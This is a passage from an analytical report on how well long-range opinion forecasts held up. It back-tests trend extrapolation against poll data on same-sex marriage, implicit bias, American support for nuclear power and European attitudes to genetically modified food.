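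The trend kept its direction and speed for about ten years. The table takes its known readings from Gallup's national series (27% in 1996, 42% in 2004, 37% in 2005 and 53% in 2011). It applies Silver's rate from 2011 onward and adds the three standard back-test forecasts, with errors in brackets.

| Forecast from 2011 | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reading | 61 | 71 | 68 | 65 |
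| No change | 53 (−8) | 53 (−18) | 53 (−15) | 53 (−12) |
| Silver's 1.5 points a year | 60.5 (−0.5) | 69.5 (−1.5) | 74 (+6) | 75.5 (+10.5) |
| Straight line (1.7 a year) | 61.7 (+0.7) | 72.1 (+1.1) | 77.3 (+9.3) | 79 (+14) |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 62.1 (+1.1) | 71.9 (+0.9) | 76.1 (+8.1) | 77.5 (+12.5) |

Until 2022, every kind of trend forecast was within 2 points of the actual figure, while a forecast of no change was 18 points too low. Four years later, the straight-line and S-curve forecasts were too high by as much as the no-change forecast was too low. Silver's forecast, which assumed a slower rate, was still slightly more accurate.

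Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* and Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux's *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (2026). The May 2026 poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points, so on its own the fall is barely larger than sampling error. But the research organisation PRRI, which interviewed more than 22,000 adults in 2025, found a similar decline. Its *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) shows support rising from 53% in 2015 to 69% in 2022, then falling to 65% in 2025.

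Most of the fall in Gallup's series happened among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 41% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Support among Democrats and independents hardly changed. PRRI's figures differ, with Republican support rising from 34% in 2015 to 49% in 2025. The two organisations use different question wording and sampling, so a forecaster looking only at Republicans would reach opposite conclusions depending on the pollster. PRRI also found that support among people under 30 fell from 71% to 67% over the decade, while support among those over 65 rose from 41% to 61%. A forecast based on younger generations continuing to raise the average would therefore also have been wrong.

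Silver's state projections are harder to score because he forecast how people would vote in 2020, whereas PRRI's 2025 poll measured the opinions of adults five years later. PRRI found majorities for same-sex marriage in 48 states, all but Mississippi (47%) and Arkansas (50%), compared with the 44 Silver projected. Silver had estimated that same-sex marriage would get 48% in a national referendum in 2012, three points below the average of polls taken a few months later. Subtracting three points from PRRI's figures would leave about 45 states with majorities. Silver's count was therefore about right, though states may have reached it a little later than he projected.

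Few actual votes are available to check Silver's forecasts. Upham (2026) notes that Nevada, California, Colorado and Hawaii have recently amended their constitutions in favour of same-sex marriage by comfortable majorities. None of these states was among Silver's late seven. Those seven never had to hold the votes he was forecasting, because the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationally in 2015. He was roughly right about opinion, but his model did not include court rulings.

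A 2014 forecast on Good Authority, a political science site, shows how easily a good fit can mislead. It compared a straight line, which reached just over 56% in 2016, with an accelerating curve, which reached about 5 points more. Gallup measured 61% that year, matching the accelerating curve. But that curve would have kept climbing ever faster, whereas the actual trend levelled off about five years later.

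This case is not typical of attitudes. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld compared rates of change across American surveys and found that most attitudes are fairly stable and that views on same-sex marriage are among a few fast-moving exceptions. People remember Silver's projections partly because the trend was so strong. A straight-line forecast for an attitude that then stopped changing would have attracted much less attention, and probably nobody would have checked its accuracy.

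### Forecasts of bias

The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji made the other long forecast and have since checked its accuracy themselves. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), they used 4.4 million Project Implicit tests to track bias about sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight. Within a decade, every explicit measure moved toward neutrality, as did the implicit measures for sexuality, race and skin tone.

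Charlesworth and Banaji forecast with ARIMA models, which predict a series from its past readings, past errors and seasonal pattern, and add a steady slope where the data support one. Each forecast has a range that widens the further ahead it goes. In a later essay, they predicted that implicit anti-gay bias would reach zero between 2025 and 2045, and that implicit age and disability bias would not reach zero within 150 years.

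In the first check, the readings for 2016 to 2020 followed the forecasts made from the 2007 to 2015 readings, even though several kinds of bias rose for about a year around 2016 before falling again. By 2020, the method had a good record and data from millions of respondents.

The next check, in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), compared forecasts made from data up to 2020 with 2.5 million new tests from 2021 to 2024. The models predicted that most of the twelve biases would fall and the rest would stay flat, but all of them rose. The table gives some of the values at the end of 2024, where zero means no bias. The implicit scores are differences in response speed, and the explicit ones use a scale from −3 to +3. The no-change column repeats the value from the start of 2021.

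| Bias | ARIMA forecast | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-gay, implicit | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Anti-gay, explicit | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Anti-Black, implicit | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Anti-Black, explicit | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Dark skin, explicit | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Body weight, explicit | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

A forecast of no change was more accurate than the model in nine of the twelve series and tied with it in the other three. That forecast had a slight advantage because it started from a reading taken just after the model's data ended. The model's MASE was above 1 in six series. It was highest for implicit age bias, at 2.08, even though the model had correctly predicted that this bias would stay almost flat.

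Most of these errors are small. The explicit anti-gay forecast missed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The ranges were more reliable than the central forecasts. Charlesworth and colleagues describe most of the trends as having left the 80% range, but by their own monthly counts, an average of 82% of months across the twelve series fell inside it, about what an accurate 80% range should give. The ranges also showed that a rise was possible, while the central line and the date when bias was due to vanish would have misled a reader who looked only at them.

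The updated model, which forecasts from January 2025, puts neutrality on implicit anti-gay bias around 2039, with a range from 2029 to 2076. The old range ended in 2045. Four years of nearly flat readings raised the upper limit by three decades, which suggests that such dates reflect the latest slope more than they predict the future. Some forecasts in this research cannot be checked yet. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, has published one that implicit stereotypes about men, women and careers will take at least 134 years to disappear.

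The reversal surprised the forecasters because young respondents, whose bias had been falling fastest, showed the largest increase after 2021. Statistical tests put the turning point for most of the implicit measures in mid-2020. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political rhetoric and several simultaneous social upheavals may explain the reversal, but they identified these causes afterwards and can't separate them.

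Another weakness of the data, which national polls don't share, is that visitors to Project Implicit are volunteers, many of them sent by a teacher or employer. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted every month to the same mix of age, sex, race, education and politics, and they found the same trends among first-time visitors. Changes in that mix and repeat visits therefore don't explain the trends, but people who choose to take a bias test may still differ from those who don't.

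### Forecasts about technologies

None of these forecasts is about a technology. Scored forecasts of whether people will accept a technology are very rare, and the main exceptions are recent forecasts of opinion on AI.

Reviews of old technology forecasts provide the closest evidence, but they mostly check whether an invention arrived. The historian George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) examined predictions Americans made in those decades and found that they were less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself. Public acceptance is closer to an effect. Forecasting it decades ahead requires anticipating what the product will be like, who will own it, what will have gone wrong with it by then, and how people will feel about all that.

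Wise's finding doesn't give an error rate for attitude forecasts, because the predictions he checked did not extend poll results. An error rate for forecasts of technology acceptance has to come either from social attitudes, such as those above, or from technologies with enough poll history to test whether earlier polls predict later ones. Nuclear power has one of the longest poll histories.

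## Why did support for nuclear power change direction so often?

American support for nuclear power has changed direction about five times in fifty years. It fell from the late 1970s, recovered by the early 1990s, dipped around 2001, peaked in 2010, hit a low in 2016 and climbed back to 61% in 2025. The usual explanation, that accidents frighten people and the fear then fades, accounts for only part of this pattern. Accidents reduced support, but it was already falling before each of the three best-known ones, and the steep fall to 2016 came without any new accident.

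### Three Mile Island

No single question series runs from the early 1970s to today, so the early figures come from a mixture of questions. *Nuclear Cognition*, de Kirby and Nordhaus's review of fifty years of research, reports that surveys before 1977 consistently found 70–80% of Americans in favour. The review was written to help advocates of nuclear power make their case. Support was below 40% in some polls in the mid-to-late 1980s and back to about half by the early 1990s.

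Support for nuclear power had already dropped by 10 to 20 points in the decade before the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. An anti-nuclear movement was growing and construction costs were rising. Hultman and Koomey found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that opposition rose only moderately afterwards in the two main opinion series of the 1970s, from the pollsters Harris and Cambridge Reports. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1978 would therefore have got the direction right without foreseeing the accident.

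### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 was far worse, but its effect on American opinion is disputed. Gallup found 45% of Americans against a nuclear plant in their area in 1976 and 60% in 1979. Two months after Chernobyl it found 73%, and a Gallup writer later attributed the rise to the disaster. De Kirby and Nordhaus object that support for nuclear power fell more in the few years before Chernobyl than after it. Some polls found support rising in the six months after the disaster. Gallup's three polls over ten years are too few to settle the dispute, but more than half of the rise in local opposition had happened by 1979.

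The accidents had larger effects abroad. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) collected polls from up to 60 countries since 1977. It scored each country by dividing the share in favour by the combined share in favour and opposed, so 0.5 means an even split. The table gives the median change in this score from before each accident to after it.

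| Accident | Countries with data | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 11 | −0.11 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 | −0.33 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 32 | −0.17 |

These figures are rough. When several polls existed for a year, the researchers kept the one most favourable to nuclear power, so a change in the poll question can look like a change in opinion. In their regression on 23 countries, which controls for other differences between them, the fall after Fukushima is 0.09, about half the median in the table.

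Countries reacted very differently to the same event. After Three Mile Island, support rose in France and Sweden. After Chernobyl, opposition increased across Europe and then fell back towards its long-term trend. After a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima plant, *Reconciling nuclear risk* describes a moderate, short-lived dip in British support. The effect on policy lasted longer in some places, such as Germany and Switzerland, which decided to phase out nuclear power in direct response to the accident.

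Bauer and colleagues found that, across 11 countries, the size of the fall in support after Chernobyl predicted the size of the fall after Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84), which they attribute to cultural memory. A forecaster could use this pattern, but the response to Three Mile Island predicted neither of the later ones, and 11 countries is a very small sample. Bauer and colleagues also found that a rise in support before 2011 went with a smaller fall after Fukushima in the widest group of countries, but with a larger fall in the narrower groups.

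Researchers also disagree about the effect of distance from Japan. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) reports larger falls in support in countries closer to the accident and in those that were building reactors, based on a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. An earlier study of the same survey found larger falls further away. The survey is a weak basis for either conclusion, because interviewers asked people after the accident what they had thought before it. Bauer and colleagues compared such recollections with earlier polls and found that people overestimate how much they have changed their minds.

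In the United States, two survey series differ on whether the Fukushima accident reduced support for nuclear power. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy in a poll that ended days before the accident and 57% again a year later. Researchers at the University of Oklahoma, who have run a yearly survey since 2006, write in Innovation News Network that support for building new reactors fell from above 50% to below it after the accident and stayed there for nearly a decade. The two surveys differ in their questions and timing. Gallup's figure had slipped from 62% to 57% in the year before the accident, so a fall measured between 2010 and mid-2011 may have begun before Fukushima.

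### Gallup's series and the back-tests

Since 1994 Gallup has asked Americans whether they strongly or somewhat favour or oppose nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity. The readings up to 2023 come from the trend table in Gallup (2023), and the last one comes from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025).

| Year | Favour | Oppose | Year | Favour | Oppose |
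|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57 | 37 | 2011 | 57 | 38 |
| 2001 | 46 | 48 | 2012 | 57 | 40 |
| 2004 | 56 | 39 | 2013 | 53 | 43 |
| 2005 | 54 | 43 | 2015 | 51 | 43 |
| 2006 | 56 | 38 | 2016 | 44 | 54 |
| 2007 | 53 | 43 | 2019 | 49 | 49 |
| 2009 | 59 | 37 | 2022 | 51 | 47 |
| 2010 | 62 | 33 | 2023 | 55 | 44 |
| | | | 2025 | 61 | 35 |

Eight of these readings, including the one for 2001, come from half samples of about 500 people, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Gallup ran the 1994 poll with an industry group, the US Council for Energy Awareness, and the next reading came seven years later.

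From 2001 to 2010, support rose by 16 points, or 1.8 points a year. From 2010 to 2016, it fell by 18 points, or 3 points a year. The table shows each trend extended, with prediction errors in brackets.

| Readings used | Year forecast | Actual | No change | Straight line | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 2016 | 44 | 62 (+18) | 72.7 (+28.7) | 71.6 (+27.6) |
| 2001–2010 | 2025 | 61 | 62 (+1) | 88.7 (+27.7) | 82.8 (+21.8) |
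| 2010–2016 | 2025 | 61 | 44 (−17) | 17 (−44) | 20.8 (−40.2) |

The second straight line predicts that 17% of Americans would support nuclear power in a year when 61% did. The S-curve is hardly better, because flattening near 0% and 100% doesn't correct a forecast that goes in the wrong direction.

These cut-offs are unfair to extrapolation because anyone who has seen the series can pick the peak and the trough. Hindsight also partly explains why the 1994 figure looks good. Used as the forecast for every later year, it is off by only 4 points in 2025, but by 11 in 2001 and 13 in 2016. Its average error over all sixteen later readings is 4.4 points.

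A fairer test applies the same rule at every possible cut-off. The rule extends the average yearly change across the latest three readings in a straight line to forecast the first reading at least five years later. The series allows twelve such forecasts, with cut-offs from 2004 to 2019. The straight line misses by 11.0 points on average, and a forecast of no change misses by 6.6. The line is closer in only two of the twelve cases and ties in one. Using the average of all readings up to the cut-off does slightly better than forecasting no change, with an average miss of 5.7 points. The forecasts overlap, so they are far from twelve independent tests, but the comparison no longer depends on choosing cut-offs at turning points.

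Forecasting the past average works here because support since 1994 has fluctuated around an average of roughly 54%, with no lasting rise or fall. The method would have failed badly in the late 1970s, when the past average was above 70% but support would eventually fall below 40%.

### Energy prices, need and parties

Gallup mostly attributes the swings to energy prices, reasoning that people see a need for nuclear power and tolerate its risks only when oil and petrol are expensive. *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (Riffkin, 2016) attributes the 2016 low to cheap petrol, which had reduced worry about energy to its lowest level in 15 years. Support had fallen from 51% to 44% in one year, only slightly more than sampling error can explain (about 5.7 points for two such polls). Gallup (2019) similarly links the 2010 peak to surging oil prices.

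The political scientist Eric Smith found that Americans were more willing to build nuclear plants when inflation and petrol prices were high, even after allowing for Three Mile Island. In 2019 Kuhika Gupta and four co-authors combined nearly half a century of poll results into an index of the nuclear "mood". De Kirby and Nordhaus report that risk to energy security explained about as much of the movement in this index as all three accidents together. If they are right, a forecaster who watched only for accidents would miss much of what moves opinion.

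Worry about energy explains the latest rise in support less well. Gallup found that between 2022 and 2025, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47% to 35%, while support for nuclear energy rose from 51% to 61%. Gallup suggests that earlier inflation may have contributed, and notes that technology companies had pledged to expand nuclear power to supply their data centres. Neither suggestion has been tested. Even a solid link between support and oil prices would help forecasters only a little, because they would still have to predict those prices.

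Party affiliation explains the level of support better than its swings. In 2025, 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy. De Kirby and Nordhaus trace the divide to the 1970s, when politicians and activists took sides and much of the public, which gives nuclear power little thought, followed them. Since then, support has usually risen and fallen in both parties together. From 2015 to 2016 it fell from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that support for more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to about 60% in 2025, with increases in both parties.

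Generational change can't explain the swings either. *Will a new climate-conscious generation embrace advances in nuclear technology* (Rasch, 2024) reports that Americans born in the 1990s or later are less likely to oppose nuclear energy. That difference could raise support slowly, but it can't explain an 18-point fall in six years followed by a 17-point rise in nine.

### The same question from another pollster

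Ann Bisconti's polling firm asks Americans almost the same question as Gallup but finds much higher support for nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, set up the survey programme in 1983 to guide its communications and still supports it, as Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* acknowledges.

| Year | Gallup | Bisconti | Gap |
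|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (March) | 51 | 68 | 17 |
| 2016 (March and autumn) | 44 | 65 | 21 |
| 2022 | 51 | 77 | 26 |
| 2025 | 61 | 72 | 11 |

The autumn 2016 figure comes from NEI's *National Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (2016), the 2022 figure from Bisconti Research's *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (2022), and the 2025 figure from Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025). In May 2026 Bisconti again found 77% in favour.

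Neither sampling error nor question wording can explain gaps this large. Question order is one likely cause. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2016) points out that Gallup asks about nuclear power after questions on environmental hazards, which makes people think of danger. The samples also differ. Gallup interviews a random sample by telephone, while Bisconti's 2026 survey used 1,016 members of an online panel. The shares for and against in that survey add up to 100%, so it seems to have left out people with no opinion, but this probably explains little of the gap because they make up only 2–6% of Gallup's respondents. Industry sponsorship is a reason for caution about Bisconti's figure, but it doesn't show which of these choices raises it.

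The Gallup and Bisconti surveys differ in direction as well as level, and the difference in direction matters more for forecasting. Between 2022 and 2025, Gallup's figure rose by 10 points while Bisconti's fell by 5. Gallup's series also hit a low in 2016, while Bisconti's stayed near two-thirds. A third survey, by the University of Texas, found that support rose from 2015 to 2016, reaching 39%, with 26% opposed and 35% neither for nor against. These results weaken the argument that cheap petrol turned Americans against nuclear power in 2016, because a real change should have appeared in all three surveys.

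Support in Bisconti's series has risen from about half in 1983 to about three-quarters now, but a straight-line forecast would have failed there too. Support first reached about three-quarters around 2008, and Electricity Forum's *Three-fourths of Americans support nuclear energy* quotes Bisconti attributing the jump to growing concern about energy. Extending a straight line from 1983 through that peak gives about 82% for 2015, but Bisconti measured 68% that March and 64% that September.

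Bisconti and her industry's critics could both agree that many opinions about nuclear power are weakly held. In her 2025 survey, one graph showing that nuclear plants run at full power more of the time than other clean sources raised the share strongly in favour from 29% to 44% and cut the share opposed from 28% to 15%. Nobody knows how long the change lasted. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe another survey in which nearly 20% of those who said they opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more.

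### Who predicted the turns?

Few people published dated predictions about support for nuclear power, and those who did rarely gave a number, so only the direction of their predictions can be checked. After Three Mile Island, *Nuclear reactions* reviewed the survey data and found "little reason for optimism" about public attitudes. That held for the rest of the 1980s but not for the next decade. By 1994, 57% of Americans were in favour.

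In March 1999 Scott Peterson, an NEI spokesman, said there might be an appetite for more large plants in another decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Gallup measured support at only 46% two years later but at 59% in March 2009, so Peterson was right about opinion at the date he gave. In April 2001, weeks after the 46% reading, the sociologist Eugene Rosa judged in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that the prospects for a renewal of nuclear energy looked better than at any time in several decades, because of climate change and the health effects of burning fossil fuels. Support rose by 10 points in the next three years, but his reasons are more doubtful. The Oklahoma surveys found that climate and environmental benefits have little or no effect on support once people weigh them against reliability and risk.

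A prediction in Bisconti's 2016 article did worse. She expected energy to remain abundant for years, so she thought continued support would depend on the public learning why the country needed nuclear energy in particular. But petrol prices had soared by 2022, and support rose in both her series and Gallup's although the public had learned little. In her 2025 survey, only 30% picked nuclear as the most reliable clean energy source, and more picked solar.

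After their July 2022 survey, the Oklahoma researchers wrote that energy insecurity and strain on the electricity grid would probably raise support for nuclear power. Support in Gallup's polling then rose by 10 points in three years, but worry about energy fell over the same period. When Gallup's latest poll showed an even split, De Kirby and Nordhaus also saw a chance of a significant shift. They hoped that climate change and small reactors would win over people on the left. Support did rise, but Republicans and independents drove the increase after 2023.

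Most of these forecasters got the direction right, which is better than straight-line extrapolations did. But most of them predicted a recovery when support was at or below its usual level, and expecting a return to the average would have worked as well.

### A reactor in one's own area

General support for nuclear power is weak evidence that people would accept a plant nearby. In March, Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they would favour building a nuclear plant in their area, and 45% said yes while 53% were opposed. Gallup had last asked this in 2007.

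| Year | Favour a local plant | Oppose | Favour nuclear energy in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34 | 63 | 46 |
| 2004 | 37 | 59 | 56 |
| 2005 | 35 | 63 | 54 |
| 2006 | 42 | 55 | 56 |
| 2007 | 40 | 59 | 53 |
| 2026 | 45 | 53 | 61 (2025) |

Support for a local plant has been 12 to 19 points below general support every time both were measured. That gap has been steadier than either series, so a forecaster who knew general support could have estimated local support fairly well. Extending the local trend would have worked less well. Local support rose by one point a year from 2001 to 2007, and continuing that line gives 59% in 2026, which is 14 points too high. A forecast of no change after 2007 is 5 points too low.

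Opposition to local plants is also more intense than support. In 2026, 34% of Americans strongly opposed a plant in their area, down from 44% in 2007, while 18% strongly favoured one. Strong opponents are the people most likely to attend hearings, sue or vote against a project. Far fewer people strongly oppose nuclear energy in general, only 5% in the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026).

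Bisconti argues that Gallup's question exaggerates local opposition, because "your area" could mean the middle of a city, where people might object to any large industrial site. When she asked about adding a small modular reactor, a type still in development, next to one of the nuclear plants nearest to the respondent's home, 70% found it acceptable. For many Americans, though, the nearest plant is far away, so they could accept a new reactor there without having to live near it. Her 2022 survey avoids this problem by asking people who live near a plant, and 86% of them accepted a small reactor there. Their answers may not hold for a town that has never had a plant.

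## Did opinion on genetically modified food, and on the technologies expected to follow it, go as predicted?

European support for GM food fell for most of the fourteen years pollsters tracked it, unlike American support for nuclear power, which kept returning to about the same average. Meanwhile, optimism about biotechnology in general fell and then recovered, and several observers wrongly took the recovery as a sign that GM food was winning acceptance.

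### Two European trends

The figures come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, which covered biotechnology in seven waves between 1991 and 2010. Interviewers asked whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, make things worse or have no effect. George Gaskell and his colleagues, who analysed the results for the Commission, summarised the answers in an optimism index. They subtracted the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists and divided the result by the percentage who gave any opinion. In 2010, 53% were optimists, 20% were pessimists and 7% expected no effect, so the index was 33 ÷ 80, or 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. From 1996, interviewers also asked whether GM food should be encouraged.

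The table averages the country figures in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), counting each country equally and leaving out people with no opinion. The optimism row covers the twelve countries that were members in 1991, and the GM food row covers the fifteen that were members in 1996.

| | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
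| Optimism index, biotechnology | 54 | 46 | 38 | 22 | 35 | 52 | 43 |
| Would encourage GM food (%) | | | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 |

Support for GM food fell in 14 of the 15 countries between 1996 and 2010, and in 11 of them by 20 points or more. It dropped from 49% to 10% in Greece and from 65% to 30% in Finland. Support hardly changed in Denmark (33% to 32%) and Austria (22% to 23%), where it was already low.

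A second measure shows the same trend. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, a Eurobarometer report by Gaskell's team, counted as supporters only people who found GM food useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. It compared them with people who rejected GM food on all three counts and also thought it risky. On this measure, average support in the fifteen countries was 61%, 47%, 53% and 42% in the four waves from 1996 to 2005. Each figure is 8 to 11 points higher than the one in the table, but both measures fall, rise and fall together. The European trend is better established than the American nuclear one, because the American polls differed in direction as well as level.

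### The fall of 1996–1999

Support for GM food in Europe fell by 10 points on average between 1996 and 1999, and by 28 in Greece. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably passed to people who ate infected beef. Later that year the first large shipments of American GM soya arrived in Europe, and in 1997 the EU began to require labels on some GM foods. By 1999 several governments were blocking approvals of new GM crops.

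Gaskell's team attributes Europe's crisis of confidence in technology and regulation during the 1990s to BSE, contaminated blood and other perceived failures by regulators. This explains at most part of the fall in optimism about biotechnology. The index had already dropped by 16 points between 1991 and 1996, and the Commission ran its surveys too far apart to separate the effects of BSE, the imports and the labels.

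Trust later recovered, but support for GM food did not. On the team's index, trust in the biotechnology industry rose 62 points between 1999 and 2010, and trust in national regulators rose 23 points between 2005 and 2010. Support for GM food fell another 11 points after 1999. If distrust of the authorities started the decline, restoring trust was not enough to reverse it. The researchers suggest that years of controversy may have stigmatised GM food, and that the freeze on approvals may have made people suspect a real danger.

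### The back-test

The GM food series allows the standard back-test from 2002, when it had three readings, and again from 2005. The optimism index allows a back-test from 1999. Forecast errors for the index are in index points, and the logistic curve doesn't apply because the index can be negative.

| Readings used | Year forecast | Actual | No change | Straight line | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
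| GM food, 1996–2002 | 2005 | 31.7 | 42.1 (+10.3) | 38.3 (+6.6) | 38.4 (+6.7) |
| GM food, 1996–2002 | 2010 | 27.7 | 42.1 (+14.4) | 32.1 (+4.4) | 32.7 (+5.0) |
| GM food, 1996–2005 | 2010 | 27.7 | 31.7 (+4.1) | 21.8 (−5.8) | 23.5 (−4.2) |
| Optimism, 1991–1999 | 2005 | 51.6 | 21.7 (−29.9) | −2.7 (−54.3) | |
| Optimism, 1991–1999 | 2010 | 42.5 | 21.7 (−20.8) | −23.0 (−65.5) | |

Extending the trend in a straight line from 2002 predicted support for GM food in 2010 to within 5 points, while assuming no change gave an error of 14 points. Using the average of past readings, the method that worked best for nuclear power, would have given an error of 16 points. By 2005 the straight-line method had lost its advantage because support was falling more slowly.

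Straight-line extrapolation was badly wrong about optimism about biotechnology. The index had fallen in four readings in a row, and the series looked more regular than the one for GM food. The line put the index below zero by 2005, but it was back near its 1991 level. Nothing in the first four readings showed that this trend would reverse while the GM food trend would continue.

The small rise in support for GM food between 1999 and 2002 was the most misleading part of the series. A forecaster who thought the decline had ended and extended only that rise would have predicted 49% support in 2010, which was more than 21 points too high.

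### Readings of the polls as a turn towards acceptance

In the 1990s many scientists and companies expected opposition to fade as people became familiar with GM food. By 2010, 82% of people in the EU had heard of GM food and 55% had talked about it or looked for information, but support had fallen by almost half since 1996. In a 2005 survey, people who had heard of GM food supported it no more than people who had not. Even among people with a science degree, a majority did not want to encourage GM food in 2010.

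Later commentators saw signs of a turn in the survey results but gave no figures for future support, so only the direction they implied can be checked. In March 2003, Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotechnology, European perceptions* (2003) reported that the downward trend in attitudes to GM food had changed, but the next survey found support down by 10 points. The article also said a majority were optimistic about biotechnology, although the figure was 43%, which is a majority only among people who expressed an opinion.

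*Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*, a news item from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, called the rise in optimism by 2005 good news for the sector. That was reasonable for medical biotechnology. Gaskell's team wondered whether worries about GM crops had dominated opinion in the 1990s and medical breakthroughs in the 2000s. But the same survey recorded the drop in support for GM food, so optimism about biotechnology as a whole was a poor guide to opinion on its most disputed product.

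The industry and its opponents interpreted the 2010 survey in opposite ways. According to Technology Networks' *Eurobarometer on Biotechnology 2010* (2010), the trade association EuropaBio announced that confidence and optimism were rising and that 80% of Europeans favoured biotechnology or did not oppose it. That figure matches the survey only if it includes the 20% who answered "don't know". Since 2005, the share of optimists had risen by one point and the share of pessimists from 12% to 20%. Greenpeace, in a statement reprinted in GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010), said that opposition to GM food was increasing.

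Greenpeace was right about the direction of opinion on genetically modified food. Among all respondents, including those with no opinion, support fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010, and opposition rose from 57% to 61%. The text of the Commission's report gives 27% and 57% as the 2010 results and concludes that little had changed, but the report's chart shows that those are the 2005 figures.

Other authors joined answers to different questions into one trend. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, a review of the research, cites a fall in reluctance towards GM food from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. In 2019, 60% of Europeans had heard of GM ingredients in food, so the last figure probably measures awareness rather than reluctance. *Revisiting GMOs*, a study of consumers' views of GM rice, makes the fall in support look too steep by comparing the 74% who wanted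 to encourage genetic engineering research on plants in 1991 with the 27% who supported GM food in 2005. People approve of such research more readily than they approve of the food.

### Less worry, but little cultivation

The question about encouraging GM food has no comparable results after 2010. The best later evidence comes from food-safety surveys for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Interviewers show people a list of topics, ask which they have heard of, and then ask which of those concern them most. The table uses Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022), which also gives changes since 2019, and EFSA (2025). The 2019 concern figure for GM ingredients comes from *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture*.

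| Share of EU citizens (%) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of GM ingredients in food | 60 | 56 | 59 |
| GM ingredients among main concerns | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Heard of genome editing in food production | 21 | 29 | 37 |
| Genome editing among main concerns | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Worry about GM ingredients has fallen by 2 points in six years, so a no-change forecast made in 2019 would have done well. However, the list of concerns that respondents choose from has changed since then. In 2022 EFSA added animal welfare and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which could have drawn some people away from choosing GM ingredients. When interviewers asked the same people in 2022 to name their worries about food without a list, only 3% mentioned GM organisms. In 1999, about 18% of Europeans named genetic modification among their chief concerns, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens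 toward GMOs*, but they chose from a different list.

Industry supporters argue from such figures that most Europeans hardly care about GM food. The campaign group GMWatch replies in *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away* that people worry little because shops sell few products with GM ingredients. If so, low worry is weak evidence of how people would react if GM food became common. Both sides could be partly right. The surveys can't settle the question because respondents were asked to rank their concerns, and someone can firmly oppose GM food and still choose pesticides and microplastics first.

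Farmers in the EU grew few GM crops while worry about them was low. In 2010 the EU had approved only two for growing, a maize and a potato. The year before, farmers in six EU countries had planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with 134 million worldwide. Six other EU countries had bans. The Commission was then proposing to let each government decide whether to allow GM crops to be grown, which became law in 2015. Support tended to be higher in countries that grew GM crops and lower in those that banned them. Opinion may have shaped policy, policy may have shaped opinion, or both.

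The law has since loosened for some gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the adoption of rules that divide these plants into two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Once officials confirm that plants meet this description, the law treats them like conventional ones. Plants with more extensive changes remain under the strict GM rules and need a risk assessment and authorisation. Parliament insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants from the first category, and most early GM crops carried those traits.

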